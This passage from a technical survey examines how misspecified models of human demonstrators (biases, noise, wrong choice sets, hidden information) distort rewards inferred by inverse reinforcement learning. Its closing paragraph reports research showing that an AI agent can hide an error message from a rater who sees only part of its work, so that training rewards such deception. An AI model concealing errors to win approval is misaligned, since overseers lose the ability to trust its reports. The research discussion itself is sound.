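Under the bound, a better model of the demonstrator lowers the largest possible error in the reward, and with c fixed, the error must go to zero as the divergence does. Before then, a particular improvement can still make the reward worse, especially if it corrects one of two biases that had been offsetting each other. Hong and colleagues therefore claim slightly more than the bound supports when they write that, under their assumptions, refining the model will monotonically improve the accuracy of the reward.

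### Where the assumption fails

Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them prefer vanilla. More generally, once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it must not become more attractive again as the parameter rises further.

This is true for a single choice between options whose rewards are parameters, but it can fail when the person has to plan. In a small counterexample by Hong and colleagues, a person stands in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Up is the best move when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between, so the probability of going up falls and then rises again as θ increases. This can happen whenever an action leads to a further choice between goals, because the action's long-run value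 is then a maximum over several possibilities.

The assumption that the log-probability of every action is concave can also fail when actions have uncertain outcomes. If it held, the learner's total loss would be convex, so any local minimum would also be a global minimum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that under the maximal causal entropy model, the likelihood loss is generally not convex in such problems.

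The same paper also offers a way around this. The usual algorithm for the entropy model minimises a different loss, which is convex whether or not outcomes are certain. With unlimited data, this loss equals the trajectory divergence up to a constant and a scale factor. The repaired argument above therefore applies to whole trajectories if the loss's curvature stays above some positive minimum over the range of rewards considered. The probabilities of individual actions needn't be log-concave. For their own results, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour need positive curvature only at the best-fitting reward, because they prove that the curvature cannot change too abruptly near it.

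### Illusions of control and short sight

To apply their bound to real biases, Hong and colleagues calculate how far two of them can move behaviour. One is a false belief about how the environment works. People underestimate the effect of inertia on moving objects, for example, and overestimate their control over chance events. Hong and colleagues represent this illusion of control by raising the true transition probabilities to a power n and rescaling them to sum to 1. With n = 2, someone whose actions succeed 70% of the time and fail in one particular way the other 30% believes that they succeed 84% of the time. For entropy-maximising policies, the divergence is then at most

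2 · |A| · R_max · Δ_P / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and Δ_P is the largest total difference between the believed and assumed probabilities for any action. The other bias is *myopia*, which here means discounting at a lower rate γ∗ than the γ̃ that the learner assumes. The limit in that case is

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ∗| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ∗))

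Both limits are proportional to the size of the bias, but the second can be too large to exclude any behaviour. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.95 and 0.90, it comes to 80 nats. No behaviour could be that far from the model, because rewards of this size limit how strongly the model can favour one action over another. Even a demonstrator who always took the action least likely under the model would be at most about 41 nats away if the learner assumes a discount rate of 0.95, and 21 if it assumes 0.90. Multiplying the 80 nats by 2/c, with c = 0.105, would limit the squared error to about 1,500, but two numbers between −2 and 2 have a squared distance of at most 16.

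Some of this looseness is avoidable, because at one step the proof adds up the errors in all the action values where a weighted average would do. Using the average reduces 80 nats to 20, which is still barely below the maximum. Most of the looseness comes from the factors 1/(1 − γ), which allow a small bias to build up over a long future. Even for rates of 0.95 and 0.949, the original formula gives about 3 nats, so it isn't much help with small errors either.

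### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

Loose bounds allow for small errors, and Hong and colleagues found small errors in their experiments. The first set used three eight-by-four gridworlds. The demonstrator can head for a distant goal worth 3, past lava squares that trap her with a reward of 0, or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Her moves go astray 30% of the time. A demonstrator with an illusion of control underestimates that risk and heads for the goal too readily, while a myopic one settles for the waypoint. The learner assumed neither bias and had to infer the value of the goal.

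In all three gridworlds, and for both biases, a small divergence came with a small error in the inferred reward, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence rose. The divergence also predicted the error better than the size of the bias did. The same false belief about the risk of going astray caused a much larger error in one gridworld than in the others, but it also changed the demonstrator's behaviour more there.

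The second set used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires engines to bring a spacecraft down on a pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated demonstrators misjudged the effect of their engines, others had not finished learning to play, and the pattern was the same as in the first set.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls. Most misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off-centre. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten players and used it as the demonstrator. They gave the learner a series of models of the demonstrator, starting with near-optimal play and mixing in more of the imitation policy each time. As its share rose, both the divergence and the error in the pad's inferred position fell.

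These results are good evidence that ordinary biases don't behave like the adversarial demonstrator. They are weaker evidence about reward inference in general, because in every experiment the learner inferred a single number. In the gridworlds it chose among 64 values between 1 and 4, so it couldn't infer that the goal was worth less than the waypoint, or that lava was attractive. With only one unknown, different rewards are also unlikely to explain the same behaviour.

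The human experiment is also limited because it improves the wrong model by mixing it with the right one, which always reduces the KL divergence and moves the model straight towards the truth. Psychologists who improve a model by discovering one bias at a time cannot count on approaching the truth so directly, as the soup example shows. The experiment also pools ten players, which removes the individual differences a learner would face when inferring what one particular person wanted.

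### Two results that seem to conflict

Skalse and Abate object to this analysis because Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how much two rewards differ, because the assumption that a single reward fits best is false in most real problems, and because strong log-concavity is "a rather opaque condition that is left mostly unexamined". The last complaint is a little harsh, since Hong and colleagues published a counterexample to their own assumption and warned that relying on the bound when the assumption fails could lead to catastrophically bad inference. But they did not establish how often the assumption holds. Their experiments compare divergence with error, which is consistent with log-concavity but doesn't test it.

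The first objection explains most of the apparent conflict. Suppose the worker, like the soup lover in the earlier example, has a preference so weak that a slight bias reverses it, and the learner infers −0.01 instead of 0.01. The two parameters differ by only 0.02, and the divergence is 0.00005 nats. With c = 0.105, the bound allows an error of up to 0.03, so this error is within it. The STARC distance between the two rewards is still 1. Hong and colleagues' theorem and the perturbation theorem therefore both hold in this case.

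The two analyses can be combined. If the true reward's canonicalised form has length L, an error of up to L · sin(2 arcsin ε) keeps the STARC distance within ε, as before. Substituting Hong and colleagues' bound, with unlimited data, gives a sufficient condition on the model:

divergence ≤ (c/2) · L² · sin²(2 arcsin ε)

For the three lunches worth 3, 2 and 1, L is 1.41. If the learner considers only canonicalised rewards of length 2 or less, c is about 0.06. To guarantee a STARC distance of at most 0.1, the model must be within 0.0024 nats of the worker's behaviour, roughly the difference made by moving three percentage points of her lunches from the canteen to the café. This requirement is demanding but not unreasonable. If her lunches are worth a tenth as much, L² is a hundred times smaller, and the model must be accurate to about 0.3 percentage points.

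The formula contains the two limits that the perturbation theorem also requires. A maximum on the strength of preferences keeps c above zero, and a minimum keeps L above zero. Log-concavity provides only the maximum. Hong and colleagues don't need the minimum because they measure error in absolute terms, which may well be more sensible for someone who will use the reward to choose soup or salad for the worker.

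The objection about uniqueness is more serious. Suppose the learner treats the rewards for soup and salad as two separate parameters instead of inferring only the difference. Adding 1 to both leaves her behaviour unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero and no positive c exists. That change is harmless, but the curvature is also zero for potential shaping at the learner's discount rate, which is harmful if the rate is wrong. Skalse and Abate's theorems about wrong discount rates and transition probabilities depend on changes of this kind. Assuming log-concavity rules these changes out, which is why Hong and colleagues can derive an error proportional to the bias, while Skalse and Abate find that the error can be large enough to make the inferred reward useless. In the longer version of their analysis, Skalse and Abate list the failure to treat ambiguity and misspecification together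 as a further objection.

So the optimistic result suits problems in which the designer knows most of the reward and only a few numbers are missing, such as the value of a goal relative to a known alternative. The pessimistic result applies when the reward function has a free number for every transition. Later work has not always distinguished the two. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Hong and colleagues, alongside Skalse and Abate, for the claim that reward inference can be highly brittle, but does not mention that Hong and colleagues also found the optimistic result.

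### Choosing where to watch

One response to ambiguity is to observe the demonstrator in several environments, as in the example of the café with different opening hours. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change an object's friction or weight, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

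The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment whose demonstrations would be most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The measure of information is again curvature, this time of the best achievable value as a function of the reward parameters. If the demonstrator follows the entropy model, the loss from using the inferred reward in any of these environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n over n rounds of demonstrations, and this rate does not depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, an error remains if behaviour there depends on parts of the reward that the observed environments don't reveal.

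In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as simple cycling was after 100. It often chose mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal, so her aimless wandering showed that all the squares she could reach were equally good.

The simulated demonstrators in these tests followed the assumed model exactly, but Villin and colleagues also prove a result for ones that don't. They suppose that some other reward, close to the true one, explains the demonstrator's behaviour in *every* available environment. The learner then converges on this substitute reward, and its loss has two parts. The first shrinks with more demonstrations. The second is proportional to how far the demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible under her true reward, and it remains however many demonstrations the learner sees.

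Misjudged randomness is their main example. Let η be the inverse of the entropy weight α, so that it plays the part of β, and suppose the learner assumes η when the demonstrator's true value is η_E. She then behaves as if her reward were multiplied by η_E/η, and her shortfall is at most

(η_E/η − 1)² · K

where K depends on the true reward and the environments. For the single choice between lunches worth 3, 2 and 1, with η = 1, K is the variance of the reward she gets from day to day, which is 0.42. A 10% error in η therefore costs at most 0.004, and a 20% error at most 0.017. Because the bound is quadratic, small errors matter very little.

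This is consistent with the earlier finding that a wrong β does no harm, because that finding concerned only the policy order. Villin and colleagues assume that the system, like the demonstrator, maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Under that objective, a system with an inflated reward acts less randomly than it should.

Their condition is close to the one that Skalse and Abate found necessary for robustness, namely that the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward. It is stricter because that different reward must be the same in every environment. For example, suppose their learner, which doesn't discount, watches someone who discounts by a factor of 0.95 per step. In an environment where the goal is five steps away, she acts as if it were worth 77% of its true value, and in one where it is fifty steps away, only 8%. No single value for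 the goal explains her behaviour in both environments, so the bound does not cover her.

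## How much damage do human planning biases do in experiments?

The theorems describe the worst that a bias can do to an inferred reward. To find out what ordinary biases do, researchers give a simulated demonstrator a known reward and a known bias, run a learner that ignores the bias, and compare the inferred reward with the true one. Hong and colleagues' simulations produced only small errors, but the learner had only one unknown number to infer. In studies with more unknowns, the results range from almost no loss to inferences worse than a guess.

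### A lapse read as a preference

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a woman called Alice who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. She is a naïve hyperbolic discounter, so she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind.

Suppose a doughnut is worth 4 to her when she eats it and −2 one step later, while the café's food is worth 0 when she eats it and 6 one step later. A reward d steps away has weight 1/(1 + d). When she sets out, the café is five steps away and worth 6/7, or 0.86. The doughnut shop on her route is three steps away and worth 4/4 − 2/5 = 0.60. Another branch of the same chain, two steps away in a different direction, is worth 0.83, so she heads for the café. But at the door of the doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 4 − 2/2 = 3, and the café, now two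 steps away, is worth only 6/4 = 1.5.

Without discounting, the café is worth 6 to her and the doughnut 2. When she eats a doughnut, a learner that allows for random mistakes but not for temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts. Her route is evidence against this, because someone who wanted a doughnut from the start would have gone to the nearer branch. The learner can only treat the route as another mistake.

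Evans and colleagues also considered three trips by one person, who ate doughnuts on two of them. On the other, she went the long way round to the café, avoiding the doughnut shop. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts. Their model, which allows for temptation, gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also thought she prefers the café. The stated margin of error is 7 percentage points, but the 95% margin for a sample of 50 is about 14, so opinion may have been evenly split. An even split would still differ considerably from a count of her meals, which favours doughnuts two to one.

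False beliefs also make behaviour ambiguous. If she takes a long route that passes a closed noodle shop, she may be avoiding temptation, or she may think the shop is open. People who knew nothing about her beliefs or earlier choices explained her trips more often by false beliefs or simple preferences than by temptation. Another group, who had already seen two trips suggesting that she liked the café, rated temptation as the best explanation. These experiments compare the model with human judges, so they can't show how far either is from the truth.

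### Eight changes to the Bellman equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the error directly. They start from the Bellman equation, written here for the long-run value V(s) of a state:

V(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) )

Each bias changes one part of this equation.

| Bias | Change to the equation |
| --- | --- |
| Boltzmann noise | An average weighted by exp(β · value) replaces the maximum |
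| Illusion of control | Pⁿ, rescaled to sum to 1, replaces P |
| Optimism | P · exp(ω · (r + γV)), rescaled, replaces P |
| Prospect bias | log(1 + r) replaces a gain r, and −c · log(1 + \|r\|) replaces a loss |
| Extremal bias | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV replaces r + γV |
| Myopic discounting | A lower γ |
| Myopic horizon | The planner looks only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V)/(1 + kV) replaces r + γV |

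Extremal bias represents people who judge an experience by its most intense moment. With α = 1, only the best single reward along the way counts. The hyperbolic discounting model values a single reward R that is t steps away at R/(1 + ktR), so larger rewards lose value faster. This matches the usual formula only when R is 1.

The main tests used 20 random decision processes with ten states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, giving 64 possible reward functions. The learner observed the demonstrator for 3, 15 or 30 steps and calculated the exact probability of each reward function. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Before any observations, the learner gives each reward function a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of 4.16.

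In one set of tests, the learner assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10, whatever the demonstrator's actual bias. Its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to improve on this. Confusing the two kinds of myopia also did less harm than assuming Boltzmann noise.

When the learner knew the bias exactly, every bias except prospect bias had some strength at which the demonstrator revealed more about her reward than an optimal one did. After 30 steps, the most informative was optimism with ω = 3.16, followed by the "illusion of control" with n = 0.1. Despite its name, the latter makes outcomes seem more random than they are when n is below 1. Chan and colleagues picked the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, so they showed that irrationality can be informative,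 but not that people's actual biases usually are.

### Why an irrational demonstrator can reveal more

Suppose a person can take a nearby reward x at once or walk two steps further for a reward of 4. The learner is given the value of the further reward but assigns equal probability to x being 0, 1, 2 or 3. A person who doesn't discount future rewards walks to the 4 in every case, so her behaviour provides no information about x.

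Suppose she discounts at 0.6 per step. The distant reward is worth 4 × 0.6² = 1.44 to her, so she takes the nearby one if x is 2 or 3. A learner that has her discount rate can rule out half the possibilities after one choice. If it also observes her choices when the distant reward is one step and three steps away, it can determine x exactly. The patient person would choose the distant reward at all three distances.

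The same bias is harmful if the learner assumes she is patient but noisy. When x is 2 and she takes it, her choice would be a serious mistake for a patient person. It would be a much smaller mistake if x were 3, so a learner with β = 10 gives x = 3 a probability of 99.995%. Its log loss is 10, compared with 1.39 for a uniform guess. The table gives the log loss after a single choice, averaged over the four possible values of x.

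| Demonstrator | Learner's assumption | Average log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient | Patient, no noise | 1.39 |
| Short-sighted | Short-sighted, no noise | 0.69 |
| Short-sighted | Patient, β = 1 | 1.11 |
| Short-sighted | Patient, β = 10 | 3.19 |

Chan and colleagues found the same benefit in a simulation of a driver merging between two cars. The four possible rewards differed in how much the driver cared about keeping to her target speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and the learner's log loss was 1.38, about the same as for a guess. With a shorter planning horizon, a driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, while one who cared less merged normally. The loss was 0.82 with a horizon of five steps, as we would expect if behaviour separated one reward from the other three, and 0.69 with three steps, as we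 would expect if it separated two from the other two.

Optimism is informative partly because its effect depends on the stakes. With ω = 3.16, an optimist who has an even chance of gaining or losing 1 believes she has a 99.8% chance of winning. If the stakes are only 0.1, she believes the chance is 65%. Her willingness to gamble therefore shows how large the rewards are as well as which outcome she prefers.

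Ordinary noise in the demonstrator's choices can also help the learner, as it did with the office worker's lunches. Chan and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator can fully reveal a reward in cases where an optimal demonstrator reveals nothing about it. Their proof assumes that the learner knows the exact probability of each action. With β = 1, estimating these probabilities well enough to distinguish a preference of 9 from a preference of 10 would take tens of thousands of observations.

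### How much noise to assume

In the table above, a learner that ignores short-sightedness does worse than a guess when it assumes β = 10, but slightly better than a guess when it assumes β = 1. Some of the damage in Chan and colleagues' tests may therefore come from assuming too little noise.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether a well-chosen β can make up for a bias that the learner doesn't model. Their simulated demonstrators were myopic, extremal or optimistic, and moved around gridworlds where the reward depended on each square's colour. The first learner assumed β = 1. The second used the β that best fitted five demonstrations for each of four known rewards. The third modelled the true bias. Each learner then inferred an unknown reward from five demonstrations, and the researchers measured how much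 true reward a system would lose by optimising the learner's average estimate.

Fitting β reduced the loss for myopia and extremal bias, but not for optimism. For the first two, a learner that knew the bias often still did much better. The fitted β for a myopic demonstrator was nearly the same whatever her reward, so the learner could treat much of her short-sightedness as noise. For an optimist, the best β varied more with the reward, so a value fitted to known rewards was less useful for inferring a new one.

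The Boltzmann-rational model could fit a demonstrator's behaviour closely and still give the learner little basis for choosing the true reward. This happened when the demonstrator had a very low discount rate of 0.1, because nearly all the rewards that the researchers sampled fitted the behaviour about equally well. Extreme optimism or pessimism caused the same problem, but there all the rewards fitted about equally badly.

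Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. The theorem that a wrong β does no harm assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, unlimited data and rewards the learner can scale freely. In these experiments, the learner had five demonstrations and a fixed list of 1,000 possible rewards. When β was too high, the learner treated each mistake as stronger evidence about the reward than it was.

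If the demonstrator keeps making the same mistake, a lower β only slows the learner's shift toward the wrong reward. In the example with the nearby reward of 2, the learner with β = 1 has a log loss of 1.34 after one choice. If she makes the same choice ten times and the learner treats each as independent evidence, the loss rises to 8.1.

Ghosal and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven people. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations, which people found hard to give because the controls were slippery. It made little difference to inference from comparisons between two routes, which people made almost perfectly. To fit β, the researchers had to tell people which reward to pursue, which they acknowledge may be difficult outside a laboratory.

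### Nearly all of the reward, or almost none

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, found that many unmodelled biases caused very little loss of reward. They used 14 by 14 gridworlds in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One of their learners used an exact planner and assumed the demonstrator was close to optimal. The researchers planned optimally with the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned. They tested each demonstrator with and without Boltzmann noise.

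| Demonstrator's planning | Without noise | With noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 98.1% | 8.7% |
| Naïve hyperbolic | 96.1% | 47.7% |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | 96.7% | 48.0% |
| Myopic | 87.5% | 83.4% |
| Overconfident | 97.5% | 8.7% |
| Underconfident | 98.9% | 92.1% |

Without noise, only myopia did substantial damage. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works well as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, because a system that knows where that square is can go there and stay. A myopic demonstrator may settle for a smaller reward nearby and never get there. An overconfident demonstrator underestimates her chance of slipping and takes a risky route, but she is still trying to reach the best square.

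Noise did much more damage than the biases in most cases, presumably because the learner took random moves as evidence about the reward. In a separate comparison of learners that planned with a neural network, assuming Boltzmann noise instead of optimality raised the result from 8.5% to 90.7% for a noisy but otherwise optimal demonstrator, but lowered it from 87.3% to 73.9% for a demonstrator without noise. The noisy myopic and underconfident demonstrators still led to results above 80%, and Shah and colleagues do not explain why.

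These results look much better than Chan and colleagues' largely because they measure something else. The learner with β = 10 was almost certain that the nearby reward was 3 when it was really 2, and its log loss was far worse than a guess would have produced. Yet a patient system that planned with this inferred reward would still walk to the reward of 4 and lose nothing. The error would matter only in a new situation. If the distant reward were 2.5, for example, the system would take the nearby reward and lose 20% of what it could have earned.

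The choice of measure can change which demonstrator seems most useful. In the merging task, Chan and colleagues also used a maximum likelihood method and compared the directions of the true and inferred reward weights. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.999 for the driver who planned three steps ahead, 0.940 for five steps and 0.350 for seven. But planning with the inferred rewards earned 94%, 98% and 86% of the best possible score, so the five-step driver was the most useful by that measure. Even the reward inferred from the seven-step driver, about 70° from the true one, was good enough for a fairly successful merge. All of these results may be too favourable, because the researchers started the search at the true weights.

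An inferred reward can earn close to the maximum even when the planner predicts behaviour poorly. After Shah and colleagues moved the walls in their gridworlds, the exact planner predicted only 25.7% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, although the reward it had inferred earned 98.1% of the maximum. Several of the five available actions were often equally good, so a wrong prediction could still be as good as the demonstrator's choice.

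### A driver who overlooks the ice

The biases above distort how a person evaluates the future, but people may also fail to notice some of what is around them. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulate drivers who attend to only some of the objects on the road. Each driver selects a set of objects at the start of a trip, then drives as if the others did not exist. She tends to select sets that lead to good driving, but attending to each object takes one unit of effort, and she may also habitually notice or ignore certain kinds of object.

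On the researchers' simplified road, reaching the goal adds 100 to the reward, hitting a parked car subtracts 100 and hitting a traffic cone subtracts 10. Ice doesn't directly change the reward, but a car on it slips sideways with probability 0.4. The researchers generated 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice. They gave an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, with a further bonus for ice between cones. It could also adjust the discount rate and two kinds of random error.

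Even the best combination reproduced the driver's behaviour poorly. She used the two ice patches between the cones about equally often, while the fitted model mostly used the first one. The model was also much more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The inferred bonus for ice would also be misleading on other roads, because a driver who likes ice might make a detour to find it, while one who ignores it would not.

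Banerjee and colleagues chose this scenario to show that inverse reinforcement learning can fail, and they tried only a few kinds of reward. If the reward could take any value on each transition, the Boltzmann-rational model could match much more closely how often the driver takes each action in each position. It still couldn't reproduce how her actions are connected. A driver who overlooks a patch of ice at the start ignores it for the whole trip, but the model chooses each action independently of what she noticed earlier.

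A learner given the reward can infer the driver's attention instead. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and recorded 125 trips by each. They could accurately estimate each driver's tendency to notice ice and cones, but their estimates for parked cars were less accurate. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that most drivers notice one in their path whatever their habits. A bias that rarely affects behaviour is hard to detect, but it also does little to distort the reward inferred in that environment.

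The method also recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, using about 12 minutes of driving for each driver. Only the other cars in the scenes followed the paths of real vehicles.

### Better predictions from nearly the same reward

Kim and colleagues modelled real pedestrians and drivers using a combination of several planners. The planners share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, from two to ten for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 for drivers, and the situation determines how much weight each planner gets. This model predicted people's actions better than the standard full-horizon method.

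To find out whether varying foresight caused the gain, they also tested a version that kept the weights fixed within each episode. It predicted 61.7% of pedestrians' actions and 67.5% of drivers', compared with 64.7% and 71.8% for the full model. Letting foresight vary from moment to moment therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement over the standard method for pedestrians and nearly half for drivers. A network that copied people's actions without inferring any reward predicted more actions correctly than either version, at 68.9% for pedestrians and 79.4% for drivers.

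The inferred reward changed much less than the predictions did. Rewards from the full model and the standard method had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Rewards from two training runs of the same method had correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for drivers. Changing the planning model therefore affected the reward only slightly more than repeating the training did.

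This may be partly because none of the planners is completely short-sighted. Each adds up rewards for a limited number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the value of everything after that. The standard method's assumption may therefore be less wrong here than for Chan and colleagues' demonstrators, who ignore everything beyond their horizon. Agreement between the two methods also doesn't show that either is accurate, because they could share the same error and nobody knows the true rewards of the 99 participants.

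## What if the demonstrator sees other options, has other information or is trying to teach?

Even when a demonstrator plans perfectly, a learner can infer the wrong reward if it models her situation incorrectly. She may have had fewer options than the learner assumes, or information that it lacks. She may also have been trying to teach somebody what the reward is instead of trying to earn it.

### Options the person never had

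A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in bright packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts in it. A learner that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) use this example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* to introduce *choice set misspecification*, where the learner is wrong about which options a person chose from.

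The learner assumes that the demonstrator made a Boltzmann-rational choice among the options it thinks she had. An option she didn't choose affects the inference only if the learner thinks she could have chosen it.

Freedman and colleagues set aside cases in which the demonstrator chooses something outside the assumed set of options, because the learner can then detect that the set is wrong. They classify the other cases by whether the assumed set omits some of her real options, adds options she didn't have, or does both, and by whether the best option across the two sets was open to her. This gives five classes rather than six, because if the assumed set only omits options, the best one must have been open to her.

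The office worker's lunches illustrate all five. The canteen is worth 3 to her, the café 2 and the sandwich 1. The learner is given these three values but not which lunch each belongs to, and it initially assigns equal probability to all six possible orders. After observing her take the best lunch open to her, it updates the probabilities with β = 1 and uses them to average the six rewards. The last two columns give the STARC distance between this average and her true reward when the learner uses the real set and when it uses the assumed one.

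| Open to her | Assumed by the learner | Her choice | Distance, real set | Distance, assumed set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | Canteen, café | Canteen | 0.50 − 0.24 = 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Canteen, café | All three | Canteen | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Canteen, café | Canteen, sandwich | Canteen | 0.50 | 0 |
| Café, sandwich | All three | Café | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Café, sandwich | Canteen, café | Café | 0.50 | 0.87 |

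Whenever the canteen is open to her, the learner correctly ranks the canteen first, whichever set of options it assumes she has. Assuming too many options can even help. In the second row, the learner counts the sandwich as rejected. She didn't have that option, but she would have rejected it if she had.

The learner's errors start when the canteen is shut but the learner treats it as open. If it assumes all three lunches were available, it still correctly infers that she prefers the café to the sandwich. In the last row, it also leaves out the sandwich, so it treats her choice as one between the canteen and the café, and ranks the canteen last. If the café later closes and the canteen reopens, a system using this reward will give her a sandwich, the worst of the three lunches.

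Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such errors with simulated people crossing four 20-by-20 gridworlds towards a goal worth 2. The learner had to infer the value these people placed on lava and on each extra step. For each class of error, the researchers drew six random pairs of real and assumed sets per gridworld. They then compared the true reward a system earned after learning from each set.

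The median loss was zero in every class, so the error usually made no difference to the system's performance. The average loss was within 0.04 of zero whenever both sets contained the best route. When the person lacked the best route, the average was 0.23 if the assumed set was too large and 2.06 if it was partly different. A few very large losses produced the 2.06 average, and a single loss of 24.7 accounts for half of it. The worst inferences occur when the person picks the least bad of several bad routes and that route happens to be the worst in the assumed set, because the learner then infers that she prefers lava and long walks.

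In another test, with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the learner assumed she had also rejected a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. This one mistaken assumption caused a loss of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would choose the same thing from the real set of options as from the assumed set, and if each pair of sets is equally likely to occur with the two swapped. In the first two rows of the table, swapping the sets turns an error that adds 0.24 to the distance into one that removes 0.24, so the two errors cancel out. But the result only holds on average, and designers may not err equally in both directions. They will probably assume too many options more often than too few, because it is easier to list what a shop stocks than what a shopper noticed.

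The paper suggests erring towards a large set anyway. Its evidence that this helps is weak, since the average gain was 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 trials. A better reason is that a large set avoids the reversal in the last row, though the peanut example shows that a large set can mislead too.

In economics, *A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2017) points out that a person's choices reveal nothing about her preferences if we don't know which options she considered and assume nothing about her attention. She may have considered only what she chose. The paper therefore assumes that removing an option never makes her less likely to consider any particular set of the remaining ones. Under this assumption, if she chooses *a* less often after *b* is removed, she prefers *a* to *b*. She is at least as likely as before to consider each set without *b*, so the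 lost choices of *a* must have come from occasions when she considered both and chose *a*.

Cattaneo and colleagues give the example of an online shopper who prefers product c to a, and a to b. She buys a 50% of the time when all three are available, but only 15% of the time without b, because the search engines then show her different products. A standard model of attention fits her purchases exactly but ranks c last, even though it is her favourite. Their method recovers only her preference for a over b, which is correct.

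This caution prevents the method from inferring any preferences of a Boltzmann-rational person who considers every option, because she never chooses an option less often when another is removed. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) finds a similar problem in a related model, where the option that appears best under full attention can no longer be proved better than any other.

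Before trusting an inferred reward, a learner could recompute it leaving out, one at a time, the options that the person supposedly rejected. If leaving one out changes the result, someone should check that the person knew about that option and could have chosen it. A direct test would be to point out the plain packet of peanuts to the shopper and see whether she switches.

### Information that only one side has

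Suppose a quarter of patients have low blood pressure, and doctors give them treatment A and everyone else treatment B. Every patient gets the right treatment, but the dataset omits blood pressure. A learner that assumes the doctors are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 infers that B's reward is higher by log 3 (about 1.1) and that the doctors choose wrongly for one patient in four. A system that optimises this reward will give every patient B.

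Copying the demonstrator can also fail when the learner can't see what she sees. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a driver who slows down when she sees the brake light of the car in front and accelerates when the light is off, so she always keeps a good distance. Drone footage doesn't show the light, so the learner sees good results after both braking and accelerating, and concludes that either action always works. If the car in front brakes half of the time, a system that always accelerates earns half of the driver's reward, and so does one that can't see the light but accelerates as often as she does. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) notes that the guarantees for imitation assume that the learner has the same inputs as the expert.

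Earlier behaviour sometimes contains clues to the missing information. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, discuss airline staff who set profit margins using seasonal patterns that the dataset omits. A learner could partly infer the season from past prices. But those prices also reflect changes in operating costs that the staff didn't know about, and the learner would be wrong to treat the effects of those changes as deliberate. To separate the two, Shao and colleagues assume that the unknown costs simply add to the price and that costs far enough apart in time are independent. Without further assumptions, a learner generally cannot recover the experts' policy.

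The learner can also have information that the person lacks. Suppose a rater prefers one AI agent's work to another's, but that agent has hidden an error message that would have put her off. A learner that assumes she saw everything will infer a reward that favours hidden errors, and training on it will encourage more of them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that learning from raters who see only part of what happened can lead to this kind of deception. The learner needs to interpret her choice according to what she believed, as it does when a person has false beliefs about how the environment works.

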